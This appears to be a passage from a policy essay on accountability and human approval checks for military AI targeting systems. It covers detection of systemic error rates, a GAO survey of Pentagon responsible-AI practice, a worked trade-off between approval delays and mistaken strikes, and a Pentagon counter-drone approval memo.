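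Systemic failure is also hard to detect. Suppose a system's rate of mistaken strikes rises from 1% to 3%. A monitor who raises the alarm after three mistakes in 100 strikes would catch the change only 58% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 8% of the time if the rate had stayed at 1%. The monitor would also need to learn quickly which strikes were mistaken, and investigators may need weeks to establish that. Meanwhile, a design flaw repeats in every unit that uses the system, as the Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles did.

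The institutions that Santoro relies on look weak. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who work on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, and four said that their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The division that helps staff apply those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The office that tests weapons under realistic conditions also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

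Santoro's answer on accountability is reasonable. Military law already separates honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and he would apply the same scale to engineers, buyers and the leaders who deploy a system. Investigators would need to know who chose each limit, which they could learn from signed and dated authorizations.

His proposal deals much less with a leader who deliberately gives a bad order. A system can balance its errors perfectly and still attack whomever its owner names. Moving control to the design stage gives more power to whoever sets the limits, so several people in different posts should have to agree to the limits as well.

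### The claim that any delay costs lives

Some advocates of speed object to every added check on the grounds that soldiers die while officers deliberate. The objection has some force, and a rough calculation shows when it wins. A check saves more lives than it costs if

m × c × k > r × t

Here m is the share of proposed strikes that would hit the wrong target, c the share of those mistakes the check catches, k the deaths per mistaken strike, r the deaths per minute while the real target survives, and t the minutes the check adds.

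Suppose an enemy launcher kills two people every 30 minutes until it is destroyed. A human check that delays each strike by one minute then leads to about 0.067 more deaths per strike, or 67 over a thousand strikes. If 2% of the proposed strikes are mistaken, each mistaken strike would kill five people, and the check catches half of them, it prevents 50 deaths. With these invented figures, the check does more harm than good, and people who argue for human approval should acknowledge that this can happen.

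The result changes if the approver works while the gun crew loads and aims. If the check then adds only 15 seconds, the delay leads to 17 deaths and the check prevents 50. It prevents more if one also counts deaths caused by a launcher that survives because the army shot at something else. The objection to the check is strongest when launchers are already firing at people, but even then commanders can overlap the check with other work or authorize some strikes beforehand.

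The Pentagon has officially adopted a version of the objection for the process of getting counter-drone weapons to its bases. In a memorandum signed on September 28, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He gives each approval step an owner and a deadline, expects lawyers to finish their reviews in about ten days, and allows time-limited approvals when tests show low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's approval processes for these weapons as historically lengthy, so the objection is fair. The memorandum leaves the rules for firing unchanged, according to the Pentagon release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS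 Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

Named owners, deadlines and expiry dates would improve almost any approval rule. But under the memorandum, an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, and the published summaries mention no such duty for approvals. This gives a tired reviewer an incentive to approve doubtful requests. Requiring two sentences of reasons for either decision would remove that incentive and take about a minute.
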